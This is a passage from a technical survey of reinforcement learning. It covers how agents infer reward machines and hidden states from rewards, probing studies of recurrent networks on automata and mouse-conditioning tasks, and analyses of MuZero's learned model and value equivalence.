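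If "ate a cookie" is one of the events, a one-state machine can predict every reward, because the reward is 1 for eating a cookie and 0 for everything else. Xu and colleagues' algorithm would never find a counterexample to this machine. But the machine doesn't help the agent, because it doesn't track whether there is a cookie or where it might be.

Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore look for a machine that also helps to predict observations. They call a machine perfect if its state, together with the current observation o and action a, predicts the next observation and reward as well as the whole history does:

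Pr(next o, r | whole history) = Pr(next o, r | o, u, a)

A perfect machine for the cookie task has four states: no cookie, a cookie in one of the two rooms, a cookie in the red room, and a cookie in the blue room. If the agent presses the button and then finds the red room empty, the machine moves to "cookie in the blue room".

Fitting all those probabilities would take a lot of computation, so the search uses a simpler test. For each machine state and current set of events, it lists everything the agent has observed next, and it prefers machines with shorter lists. An agent in the hallway has six possible next observations: the hallway, the yellow room, and the red or blue room with or without a cookie. If the machine's state records that the cookie is in the blue room, there are only four. The search changes one transition at a time, and the agent starts a new search when it observes something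 missing from its machine's lists.

The method came close to the best possible score in the cookie task and in a second task, where symbols indicate which room the agent should go to. In a third, with two locked doors, the method did considerably better when it shared experience between machine states. Four standard deep reinforcement learning methods, three of them with LSTMs, made little progress on any of the tasks, although they received the same events. The researchers even gave these methods an advantage by plotting their best runs against the new method's median run.

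Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a world in which this shortcut may fail. A force usually drags the agent down until it presses a button. Pressing the button changes how likely each outcome is but not which outcomes are possible, so the lists stay the same length and the search may miss the button's effect.

### Noisy rewards and unreliable events

Both kinds of machine give a fixed reward for each state and event. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a mining task where this doesn't hold, because the value of the ore varies with its purity and the market. If the same sequence of events yields a reward of 5 one day and 6 the next, no ordinary reward machine of any size can reproduce both traces.

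Dohmen, Topper and colleagues (2021) allow a machine's transitions to be random in *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*. In their version of the office, the coffee machine has a 10% chance of producing weak coffee, and delivering weak coffee gives no reward. A single delivery without a reward therefore no longer refutes a hypothesis, so the learner has to compare how often each reward occurs.

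One method adapts L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton by questioning a teacher. The learner can ask about a sequence, or propose a whole automaton and ask for a counterexample. An agent has no teacher, so it must answer these questions by acting. To ask about a sequence of events, it gives itself a temporary reward for producing each event in order, learns to follow the sequence, and counts the real rewards that result. To test a whole machine, it runs the machine alongside the environment and looks for discrepancies.

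The algorithm treats two histories as different if the frequencies p and p′ of some reward after them satisfy

|p − p′| > √(½ ln(2/C)) · (1/√N + 1/√N′)

where N and N′ are the numbers of observations and C sets the tolerance for error. With C at 0.05, ten observations of each history are enough to distinguish a 90% chance of payment from none. Distinguishing 90% from 80% takes 738 of each.

In the office task, the algorithm found a smaller reward machine than the one the researchers had written. Theirs determines whether the coffee is weak at the coffee machine, while the learned one does so on delivery, when it gives a reward with an estimated probability of 91%. The rewards can't distinguish the two, because the agent finds out whether the coffee is weak only when it delivers it. Dohmen and colleagues tested only small problems, which took less than a minute each on a laptop. The running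 time grew exponentially with the number of machine states, and the algorithm had trouble when some events were very rare, since it couldn't distinguish an impossible sequence from one it had not yet seen.

The events may also be unreliable. Parac and colleagues' agent keeps a probability for each machine state instead of committing to one. In their example, a detector gives a 65% chance that the agent has just reached the coffee machine, so the agent assigns about 65% to "has coffee" and 35% to "no coffee". It looks for a new machine only when the average mismatch over many episodes is large, because any one mismatch might be a detector error. The agent also gets an error-free signal of whether each episode ended in success or failure.

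With detectors that were 90% accurate, this agent did about as well on three office tasks as one with a correct hand-written machine. An LSTM agent with the same detectors never solved them reliably. In a second environment with moving balls, the LSTM agent learned two of three tasks more slowly and made no progress on the third. With 80% accurate detectors, the new method learned to visit up to three places in order, began to falter at four and did very badly at five. Parac and colleagues explain that traces without a detection error become exponentially rarer as tasks get longer.

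### Using rewards to decide what to remember

In all these methods, a designer supplies the events. Hyde and Santos (2024) removed that requirement in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, where the agent starts with only states, actions and rewards.

In this approach, the agent first uses rewards to work out what its state needs to contain, which a designer usually decides, and then learns to act. The result is an abstract reward Markov decision process (ARMDP). Its states are pairs (s, u), where s is what the agent observes and u is the state of an inferred reward machine. The environment determines how s changes, and the machine determines how u changes and what reward the agent receives at each step.

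The agent looks for reward conflicts, which are identical steps with different rewards. Traces A and B contain one, because the step from (4, 5) down to (4, 4) earns a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. An optimisation program then assigns a machine state to every point in the traces. From a given machine state, the same step must lead to the same next machine state and earn the same reward. The program tries two machine states first and adds more only if it has to. It also minimises the number of triggers, which are the steps that change the machine's state.

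For traces A and B, one trigger is enough. The move from (4, 6) down to (4, 5) occurs in both traces, so the trigger must be either the step onto the coffee machine's square or the step off it. Either fits both traces. If the agent later leaves that square in another direction and still earns the reward, the step onto it becomes the better explanation, and the agent has found the coffee event without a coffee detector.

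Hyde and Santos tested this on four office tasks, and the agent learned to perform optimally in all of them. In three, it found the right number of machine states. In the fourth, which required coffee and mail in either order, it sometimes found only one of the two orders. It needed only a few conflicting traces, from about 4 for the simplest task to 44 for a patrol of four rooms, but the total solving time rose from 0.1 seconds for the simplest task to more than three hours for the patrol.

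Because such a model predicts the reward for every step, a single wrong prediction shows that the model is missing something. An agent that learns a representation by predicting long-run return learns less from a wrong prediction. Suppose it values a square at 0.8 and then earns nothing. Its representation may lack an important fact, but the agent may also have made a random exploratory move, or its estimates may be out of date, since Q-learning passes value back only one step at a time.

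This advantage depends on when rewards arrive. Before the agent reaches the office, every step gives a reward of 0 whether or not the agent has coffee, so even a model that predicts the reward at each step can't be proved wrong until the end. The rewards must also be free of noise, as Hyde and Santos assume.

Their breakfast task shows how much the timing of rewards matters. An agent cooks once or twice, eats and leaves. Cooking gives a reward of -0.1 the first time and -0.3 the second, and eating gives 2 for a well-cooked meal or 1 for an undercooked one. In one version, the agent received these rewards as they arose and their total again when it left. In the other, it received only the total when it left. The first version took about 6 conflicting traces and 4 seconds of solving, and the second took 22 traces and 1,103 seconds. When the task also included washing up, the first version took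 154 seconds, while the second had no stable solution after 100,000 seconds.

Both versions used the same algorithm, so this experiment shows the benefit of early rewards rather than a direct advantage over learning from return. Hyde and Santos tested that advantage more directly. They gave a deep Q-network the inferred machine state as an extra input and compared it with recurrent Q-networks, which had to learn what to remember while they learned to predict return. The first network learned at least as fast on all four office tasks, and its lead grew as the tasks became more complex. But this comparison leaves out the work needed to infer the machine. On the hardest task, the LSTM version improved slowly, so it may have been starting to track something like the machine's states without representing them explicitly.

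### Where the events come from

In most of these methods, the choice of events greatly narrows the set of possible machines. With two machine states, rewards of 0 or 1, and three possible events (coffee, office and nothing), there are 4,096 possible machines, so identifying one takes 12 bits. If each of the 108 squares counts as a separate event, there are 2⁴³² machines, and identifying one takes 432 bits. By naming coffee and the office as the events that matter, the designer provides most of the information needed to identify the machine before the system receives any rewards.

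Learning the detectors separately only partly solves the problem. Parac and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise the office events, using correctly labelled examples from 1,000 random episodes. Even the agent that had the correct reward machine fell short of the best performance when it used these classifiers.

Work on discovering the vocabulary is at an early stage. Hyde and Santos's method discovers it from rewards, but only in environments with separate, countable states and actions, and solving times are long for the harder tasks. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, infer the events and the machine together, but from an expert's behaviour instead of rewards. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) builds on a kind of machine that replaces the fixed table with matrices of probabilities and also uses probabilities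 to link observations to symbols. In principle, a system could then learn the symbols and the machine together through the gradual adjustments used to train a neural network. *RM-VLM* (2026) starts from a description of the task in ordinary language, so a person supplies structure that the other methods have to find in the data.

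## Networks tested for knowledge of a hidden state

Algorithms that infer reward machines are designed to look for hidden states. Ordinary training of a recurrent network only adjusts the weights so that the network predicts rewards better or earns more of them. The network may or may not learn to track a state it never observes.

In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) studied a simple case in which the networks took no actions and learned only to predict future reward. The tasks came from experiments on mice. In each trial, a mouse smelled an odour and received a drop of liquid 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. The drop always came in the first task, but was missing on 10% of trials in the second.

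At any moment, a trial is in one of two states: a reward is on its way, or the next event will be another odour. In the first task, the odours and rewards reveal which state the trial is in. In the second, a mouse that has just smelled the odour can't be sure that a reward is coming.

### Belief states

A belief state is a list of probabilities, one for each possible hidden state, calculated by Bayes' rule from everything observed so far. The inferring learner at the two levers used one with just two probabilities. The general rule for updating a belief is

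new belief in state i ∝ P(observation | i) · Σⱼ P(i | j) · old belief in state j

The sum over j accounts for the chance that the environment has moved from state j to state i. The first factor then gives more weight to states in which the new observation was likely, and rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the agent acts, P(i | j) also depends on its action.

In the second mouse task, a reward follows the odour in 90% of trials. Half of these rewards arrive within about two seconds. If none has arrived by then, the probability that one is still coming is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. After 2.8 seconds it is zero.

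An exact belief contains everything in the history that matters for predicting future reward, so an agent that has one can discard the rest of the history. But calculating it requires knowing how the environment moves between states and how likely each observation is, and Hennig and colleagues did not give their networks this information.

### Networks that learned only to predict reward

Each network had 50 gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are similar to LSTM units. Every 0.2 seconds it received one number for the odour and one for the reward, and it output an estimate of value. Training updated these estimates as in Q-learning, except that the network did not choose actions.

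After training, the networks' prediction errors were nearly identical to those of a model that used exact beliefs. Both matched the mice's dopamine responses, which were weaker for later rewards in the first task and stronger for later rewards in the second. This pattern would make sense if the response reflects surprise. As the wait goes on, a reward becomes more likely to arrive in the next moment in the first task, while in the second, a long wait suggests that there won't be one.

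To compare the networks with the beliefs, the researchers divided the two states into 25 smaller ones according to the time elapsed, so each belief was a list of 25 probabilities. They then fitted weighted sums of each network's activity to those probabilities. After training, these sums explained 61% of the variance in the beliefs in the first task and 67% in the second, compared with 38% and 41% before training. Training did not directly require the networks to represent the 25 probabilities, because the target was a single number.

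Hennig and colleagues found that networks with only two units predicted value just as well as larger ones, although their activity contained much less of the belief. In these tasks, value is a weighted sum of the 25 probabilities, and a network can learn to track the sum without tracking each part. The full belief would be more useful to an animal that pursues several goals in the same environment. Nayebi (2026) proves a related theorem in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. An agent must have a memory that works like a belief if its performance, averaged over a distribution of tasks, comes close enough to the best possible.

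Networks with random, untrained memories pose a bigger problem for the comparison. When Hennig and colleagues carefully chose the scale of the random weights and trained only the final weighted sum, these networks predicted value nearly as well as the trained ones, and the beliefs could again be read from their activity. Like Mikulik and colleagues' untrained LSTMs, the random memories retained traces of their inputs, which a trained readout can combine into many different quantities.

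The timing of the activity distinguished the trained networks from the random ones. In the second task, if nothing follows an odour, the exact belief returns to "waiting for an odour" after 15 steps. Most trained networks settled after about that many steps, whereas the best random ones took around 200. All the trained networks also took longer to settle after an odour than after a reward, as the beliefs do, while the random ones showed no difference on average. These timing results are better evidence than the readout that training had shaped the networks' memory to fit the task.

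### Agents that act, and memories that never learn

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022), Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst looked for beliefs in agents that chose their own actions. In one task, a signal at the start of a 50-square corridor indicated whether to turn up or down at the far end to find treasure. The agents learned Q-values with five types of recurrent network. Throughout training, the researchers estimated how many bits of information each network's memory contained about the belief.

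The information about the hidden state in the agents' memory rose with their scores. Its maximum possible value was about 6.7 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits achieved the best score. The researchers then added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. The agents received noisy readings of these too, but the information about them in memory fell during training. Learning from reward had therefore favoured the hidden facts that mattered for reward, although this correlation doesn't show that the agents used the information.

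Agents with random, untrained memories can score close to trained ones here as well. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) froze the recurrent part of their agents at its random starting weights and trained only the layers around it. Over 18 settings of tasks that require memory, one type of network scored 0.464 with a frozen memory and 0.458 with a trained one. A frozen GRU reached 89% of the trained GRU's score. A good score on such tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to track a state.

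Random memories have limits. Wang, He and Jin cite earlier work in which agents with frozen memories failed at counting tasks. In *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space*, Schwarcz (2026) tested networks on observations that several hidden variables jointly determined. Random networks did only as well as a calculation that treats each variable separately, while fully trained ones reached the optimum. Schwarcz trained both kinds on the exact beliefs rather than on rewards, so the experiment shows what the networks can represent, not what rewards lead them to learn.

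A stricter test therefore needs a state that the network has to compute, such as a running count, and training that uses only rewards.

### A hidden automaton with a known best score

In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) built such a test from finite automata, machines that move between a few states as they read a string of symbols. At each step, the agent has a 50% chance of choosing the next symbol, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether it controls the current step, and how much time remains, but never the automaton's state. It receives a single reward at the end, 1 if the automaton finished in an accepting state and 0 if not.

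In the parity task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and the agent must finish with an even count. In the counter to three, the symbols spell out a binary number, the state is that number's remainder when divided by three, and the agent must finish with a remainder of zero. The symbols determine the state exactly in both tasks, so the agent only has to work it out and remember it, without the uncertainty of the second mouse task.

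Since the automaton is known to the experimenter, the best possible success rate can be computed exactly by working backwards from the end. Let V(q, n) be the chance of success from state q with n steps left, and let c be the probability that the agent controls a step. With no steps left, V is 1 in an accepting state and 0 elsewhere. Before that,

V(q, n) = c · (best V(q′, n − 1)) + (1 − c) · (average V(q′, n − 1))

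where q′ is the state that follows each possible symbol. In parity, an agent that controls the last step and knows the state always wins, and a random last symbol wins half the time. The best possible rate is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. Random play wins 50% of the time. Allchin divides every success rate by the best possible one, so random play scores 0.67 on parity. On the counter to three it scores 0.48.

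A linear probe then tests whether the true state can be read from the network's activity. The score is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state, so a probe that detects no information about the state scores about zero.

A low probe score could also mean that the network cannot hold the state. To rule this out, Allchin trained the same type of network, a GRU, with the correct state as its target at every step. That network reached 100% accuracy, even on strings four times as long as those in training. So when a GRU trained on rewards fails the probe, the cause is the training rather than the network's capacity.

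### The effect of the optimiser

Allchin first used A2C, a basic policy-gradient method, as a deliberately weak optimiser. On parity it did no better than random play, scoring 0.66 against 0.67, and the probe was at chance. The optimiser may have been too weak, or a single reward at the end may have been too little to learn the state from. Before trying PPO, a stronger algorithm, Allchin wrote down both hypotheses and a test to decide between them, which would vary the optimiser and, separately, how each action was credited for the final reward.

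| Optimiser and credit | Parity score | Parity probe | Counter-to-three score | Counter-to-three probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C, full credit to every action | 0.66 | +0.01 | 0.51 | +0.02 |
| A2C, less credit to earlier actions | 0.65 | +0.02 | 0.66 | +0.15 |
| PPO, full credit to every action | 0.79 | +0.13 | 0.96 | +0.34 |
| PPO, less credit to earlier actions | 0.80 | +0.20 | 0.80 | +0.21 |

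Changing the optimiser generally made more difference than changing the credit. When Allchin also trained agents to report the true state, the probe reached +0.28 on parity and +0.36 on the counter. Compared with those scores, PPO with full credit recovered nearly all of the state on the counter but less than half of it on parity. Its parity score of 0.79 corresponds to winning about 59% of episodes, and results varied a lot between runs.

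More training with A2C, the weak optimiser, helped on only one of the tasks. With five times the budget, its score on the counter to three rose from 0.51 to 0.95, and the probe result rose from +0.02 to +0.34. On parity, the score stayed at 0.67 and the probe result at +0.02. Stopping at the original budget would have led to the wrong conclusion that A2C couldn't learn the counter's state, and a still larger budget might change the result for parity.

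Larger counters were harder even for PPO. On the counter to three, with a larger training budget than in the table, it reached 99% of the probe score of an agent also trained to report the state, but on the counter to eleven it reached 31%. Allchin did get good probe scores on both parity and the counter to three by adding intermediate rewards calculated from the best-play values (a form of potential shaping). These rewards contain information about the hidden state that the final reward doesn't.

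### Permutation automata

Parity is a permutation automaton, meaning that no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. Allchin compares parity with another two-state machine, which records only the last digit.

| Machine and current state | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, even | Even | Odd |
| Parity, odd | Odd | Even |
| Last digit, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Last digit, 1 | 0 | 1 |

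In the last-digit machine, each symbol sends both states to the same next state, so earlier symbols no longer matter. In parity, each symbol sends the two states to different next states, so a single error in the count makes every later state wrong unless a second error cancels it.

Allchin generated 153 new automata with three to seven states and trained five PPO agents on each. The state counted as recovered if the probe achieved, on average, at least half of the possible improvement over guessing the most common state. A score of at least 0.85 counted as good.

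| Type | Automata | State not recovered | State recovered, poor score | State recovered, good score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

The failure rate was 83% for permutation automata and 40% for the others. Using a more flexible probe or moving the threshold for recovery barely changed the result. An automaton's table shows before training whether it is a permutation automaton, so this property can serve as a warning sign, though automata without it still often fail. Allchin deliberately included many permutation automata, which are rare among randomly generated automata, so the overall failure rate is weak evidence about tasks in general.

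The proposed explanation is that early actions receive almost no useful credit. Suppose an agent playing parity chooses a 1 with ten steps left. If any later symbol is random and the agent has not yet learned to react to it, the automaton is equally likely to finish on even or odd whatever the agent chose. The choice still affects the hidden state, but it affects the chance of reward only if the agent controls all ten remaining steps, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

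For permutation automata in general, Allchin proves that the average credit reaching an action with s steps left is at most

B√|Q| · (c + (1 − c)σ)ˢ

Here |Q| is the number of states, and B limits how much any one action can change the weights. The factor σ measures how much of the difference between the states' chances of success survives one random symbol. In parity σ is 0, because one random symbol removes the difference. The proof assumes that σ is below 1 and that the agent's later actions don't depend on its present action or the symbols that follow. This is roughly true of an agent that has learned nothing yet.

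Allchin presents this only as a candidate explanation, and for parity it is probably incomplete. Early actions don't matter to a perfect parity player either, since its chance of success is 75% from both states until the last step. It needs a correct count when it makes the last choice, and that choice does receive credit. Learning to count is also difficult because an agent that misses one random symbol has the same chance of winning as an agent that ignores them all, so its reward doesn't rise as it gets closer to a complete count. The credit argument also does little to explain the 20 failures among the other automata, where early actions often still affect the outcome.

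### When observations reveal part of the state

In a further experiment, which used a counter to five, Allchin added a symbol to what the agent saw at each step. The symbol identified the true state 10% of the time and was otherwise random, with nothing to show which symbols were genuine.

| Extra symbol | Score | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Always random | 0.50 | +0.14 |
| Reveals the state 10% of the time | 0.90 | +0.38 |
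| Reveals the state 10% of the time, and the network also learns to predict it | 0.93 | +0.47 |

Most of the improvement came from the observations themselves. Learning to predict the extra symbol helped more on strings longer than those in training, where it raised the score from 0.61 to 0.80. The final reward was the same in all three versions, so when a network fails to learn a state from rewards, the reason may be more that its observations contain too little information than that the reward is inadequate.

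*State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit from adding a prediction task. The agents moved around a grid, found out by trial and error which objects could be combined, and received one reward at the end. In networks trained with PPO alone, the researchers found no readily accessible information about which stage of the task the agent had reached. When they also trained the network to predict a short description of the agent's situation, including its position and current subgoal, results improved on all the medium-difficulty tasks, but neither method solved the hardest ones. The descriptions came from the simulator, which had access to the hidden facts.

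### A missing state and a state the agent uses badly

An agent can score poorly for two reasons. In what Allchin calls a perception gap, the network could represent the state, but a probe can't recover it after the network is trained on rewards. In a planning gap, the probe recovers the state, but the agent still acts badly.

The agent trained on an automaton that checks the digits of product barcodes showed a perception gap. Its task score was far below the best possible, and its probe score was +0.03, almost at chance. The agent trained on a task in which the string had to end in 1000 showed a planning gap, with a probe score of +0.62 but a task score of only 0.41. Across the nine tasks on which agents did clearly worse than the optimum, probe scores ranged from +0.03 to +0.65, although the agents' task results looked much alike.

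Better observations or a prediction task might help with a perception gap, while an agent with a planning gap needs to learn better choices. But the probe result in the second task may reveal little about what the agent learned from rewards, because the state depends on only the last few symbols, which a random memory might also retain.

An agent with a planning gap may still use the state. Allchin tested this on a task in which the string had to end in 101, by altering the network's activity so that the probe would read a different state. Across five separately trained agents, the action changed to the one appropriate to the new state in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the agent. Random alterations of the same size produced that action in 4% to 7% of cases. Two agents were at the random level and three were above it, so some agents were using the state while still playing poorly.

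### How often agents do well without the state

An agent could also score well without tracking the state. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Agents without recurrent connections learned the task faster than recurrent ones. The non-recurrent agents' activity suggested they waited for an unusually clear moment instead of adding up evidence over time.

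In Allchin's experiments, the probe failed to recover the state of 106 automata. Agents scored 0.85 or higher on only two of these, and the median score was 0.48. Most of these agents had learned neither the task nor the state, so the experiments provide little evidence about systems that do well by using a shortcut instead of learning the state.

The networks were also small, with about 63,000 parameters, and most of the automata had eleven states or fewer. To look for similar structures outside the laboratory, Allchin inferred automata from seven records of real administrative and medical processes, including loan applications and hospital billing. None was a permutation automaton, and the agents could learn all of them. The barcode rule is a practical example of this harder kind, but nothing in the seven records suggests that such automata are common in office procedures.

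Language models gave different results in a preliminary test, because they already contained some of the state before any reward training. On strings of eight symbols, a probe of a three-billion-parameter model without this training identified the state of the counter to five with 61% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance. On strings of 24 symbols, its accuracy was near chance. Allchin then used rewards to train a model of this size on a counter to seven. Five of the six runs briefly came close to the best possible score, but four of those then scored worse than random play. Allchin probed two of these four models and could still read the state.

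## MuZero: a model trained to predict reward, value and policy

Unlike Allchin's networks, MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, has a component designed to predict what happens next, which it uses to plan several moves ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) explains that this component's predictions only have to be right about rewards, values and the choice of action. It was never trained to predict what the agent will see.

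MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, planned with a perfect simulator that contained the rules of the game. MuZero has to learn a replacement for that simulator. It receives the board or screen, its rewards, and a list of the actions available in the current position, but is not told what an action will do.

### Three functions and one loss

MuZero combines three functions, all neural networks:

s⁰ = h(observations so far)

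rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function, h, turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of a video game, into an internal state s⁰, which is a list of numbers. The dynamics function, g, takes an internal state and an imagined action and outputs a predicted reward and the next internal state. MuZero can apply g repeatedly to follow an imagined line of play without new observations. The prediction function, f, takes any internal state and outputs a policy p and a value v.

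Training uses recorded stretches of play. MuZero encodes the first position with h, then applies g to the five actions that it actually took next. At each step, the loss compares three predictions with their targets:

loss = sum over steps of (reward error + value error + policy error)

The reward target is the reward MuZero received. The value target is the final result in board games, and in Atari games it is the reward over the next several steps plus an estimate of the value from there. The policy target comes from a search, described below. A small extra term in the loss discourages large weights.

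This loss doesn't compare internal states with later observations, so the states can leave out anything that doesn't help with the three predictions, and they don't have to correspond to real positions.

### How the search uses the model and trains it

Before each move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores imagined lines of play and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the action with the highest score:

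score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value that earlier simulations found after action a, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and P(a) is the probability the policy gives a. N is the total number of visits to the actions available at that point, n(a) is the number of visits to a, and c is about 1.25. An untried action has a Q of 0. After 100 visits, an untried action with a probability of 10% has a score of 1.25, so the search soon tries it. If the policy gives it a probability of only 0.1%, its score is 0.0125 and the search will probably ignore it.

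When a simulation reaches an untried action, g predicts the reward and the next internal state, and f predicts the value of that state. The search then uses the reward and value to update the average value of each action on the path. After 800 simulations in board games or 50 in Atari games, MuZero picks an action, favouring those visited most.

The shares of visits also become the target for the policy. If the policy gave a move a probability of 10% but the search spent 60% of its visits on it, training raises that probability towards 60%. The next search then starts from a better policy. Because the search results ultimately depend on the rewards, *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) describes MuZero as trained only on a scalar reward signal, although MuZero also receives observations as input.

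### Value equivalence

Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they give the same predictions of value. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) state this precisely in *Proper Value Equivalence*, using one step of the Bellman equation. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, the step is

T(s) = expected value of [ r + γ · v(s′) ]

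where π chooses the action. A model is value equivalent to the environment if it gives the same T(s) as the environment in every state, for every policy and function in the chosen sets.

Such a model can merge situations that have nothing in common except their rewards. Lehnert, Littman and Frank give an example in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*. An agent moves around a three-by-three grid and gets a reward of 1 for stepping from the centre column into the right one. Suppose the top-left square looks like a kitchen and the bottom-left like a forest. Any sequence of moves earns the same rewards from either square, so a model can give them the same internal state. It needs only three states, one for each column, to predict every reward correctly. Moving up or down doesn't change the state in this model, so it can't predict whether the agent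 will see a kitchen or a forest.

Lehnert and colleagues also describe a model with one state, in which moving right earns a third of a point on average. This model is enough to choose the best action, but it can't predict when the reward will arrive. MuZero's loss penalises errors in the predicted reward at every step, so training favours the three-state model.

If the sets of functions and policies each include every possible one, only a perfect model is value equivalent. Grimm and colleagues therefore define a looser condition, proper value equivalence, which requires only that each policy in the set has the same value in the model as in the environment. Many imperfect models can satisfy this condition even for all policies, and they prove that the best policy in any of those models is also the best in the environment. In a grid of four connected rooms, one such model allowed many diagonal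 moves that were impossible in the real grid.

That guarantee requires the values to be right for every deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in a given state. MuZero is trained to meet a much weaker requirement. Grimm and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, reducing MuZero's loss brings the model closer to proper value equivalence for a single policy, the one it is currently using.

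A model that predicts values correctly for one policy can get them wrong for a better one. Suppose a move leads to square X, but the model predicts square W. If both squares are worth 0.5 under the current policy, the predicted value is correct. If a new policy would earn 0.9 from W but only 0.5 from X, the model overrates the move. Grimm and colleagues added a loss that also used the values of MuZero's past policies, which slightly improved performance on Atari games. Training on many different rewards is another way to rule out wrong models.

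### Results in 2019

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, although AlphaZero was given the rules. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% on a scale where 100% is the level of a human tester. The best earlier system, the model-free R2D2, had reached 1,921%, and MuZero beat it on 42 of the games. A version of MuZero designed to learn from less experience had a median of 731% after 200 million frames per game, compared with 431% for the best model-free system.

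Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a similar network on the maze game Ms. Pacman with Q-learning and no search. It learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score. They suggest that search supplies better training targets than Q-learning does, so the comparison doesn't isolate the model's contribution.

Longer searches gave early evidence of where MuZero's learned model was accurate. In Go, searching with the model worked as well as searching with a perfect simulator, even when searches ran about 100 times longer than in training. In Atari games, the benefit of longer searches levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate.

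### What the learned models contain

De Vries and colleagues trained small MuZero agents on MountainCar, a task in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. The true state consists of the car's position and speed. When the researchers plotted the internal states that h produced, they found that the agent had largely recovered this two-dimensional space, with some parts stretched or compressed. States that the car could easily move between were close together. However, the agent's observations already contained the position and speed, so it didn't have to infer them from rewards.

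The imagined states were less orderly. The researchers traced the same sequence of actions in two ways, once by encoding every real observation with h and once by encoding only the first observation and then applying g. Both paths should represent the same events, but they diverged and often occupied different regions of the internal space.

The predictions can still be right despite this drift. The loss allows MuZero to use one code for real observations and another for imagined ones, provided that f outputs the right values for both. However, what the network learns about one may not carry over to the other. In a further test, agents saw the environment only once every few steps. All of them could still solve MountainCar when they saw it every ten steps, so their models were good enough to guide the agents' own actions for that many steps.

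In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested the values directly by comparing the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned. They trained agents on cart-pole, a lunar landing task and the Atari game Breakout. Even for the agent's own policy, the predictions were accurate only for short sequences, and the errors grew with each additional step. The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced its training data.

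The errors were larger for other policies. The model predicted rewards less accurately for sequences of actions that the agent was less likely to choose. In cart-pole and lunar landing, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits how far planning can improve a policy, because a search can't identify a better plan if the model gives it the wrong value.

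He and colleagues then tested how well the model supports an unrestricted search, without the trained policy or value function. The search gave every action the same initial probability and estimated values by playing out random moves inside the model. This worked to some extent in cart-pole, but far less well than the same search with a perfect simulator. It failed completely in the other two tasks.

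In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) used a decoder to turn MuZero's internal states back into pictures. In Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the imagined boards stayed clear for a few moves but were blurred by the twentieth. In three Atari games, small moving objects blurred sooner. In Breakout, the ball was missing even from pictures of the current screen. Since the ball's position strongly affects reward, the fault may lie in the decoder, which loses little accuracy by leaving out a few pixels. The researchers also trained the decoder together with MuZero, which favored internal states that keep visual detail an ordinary MuZero might discard.

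### Why the search still works

The policy keeps the search close to familiar play. The scoring formula gives few visits to actions with a low probability under the policy, and the model is least reliable for those actions. Jinke He and colleagues found in cart-pole that the model's errors were smaller on the action sequences explored when the search used the trained policy than on those explored when it gave all actions equal probability. MuZero also starts a new search from a real observation before every move, so errors in one imagined sequence don't carry over to the next move.

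Guei and colleagues found that in Go the model sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated values, so the average over a line of play was more accurate than a single prediction. In Pong the errors stayed within a limited range but tended to go in the same direction, and averaging made no difference. Much larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku but reduced scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman once they reached thousands of simulations.

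A third reason is that much of the benefit of search comes during training. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) removed the full search from different parts of MuZero on eight tasks. The table shows scores on a scale from 0% for an untrained policy to 100% for the complete system.

| Where the agent used the full search | Median score |
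|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked only one step ahead) | 46.7% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| To compute targets for the policy | 68.5% |
| For both of these | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions after training | 100% |

By the end of training, the policy alone provided most of the benefit of search, though search after training remained important in Go and in a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. Searching only two steps ahead during training produced reasonable policies even in Go and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

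Hamrick and colleagues also found that performance collapsed when they replaced the usual search with one that tried all actions equally, even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model. The likely cause is the value function, which, like the model, had learned mostly from positions that the agent's own policy reached. A better model would therefore not be enough to make MuZero plan well in unfamiliar situations.

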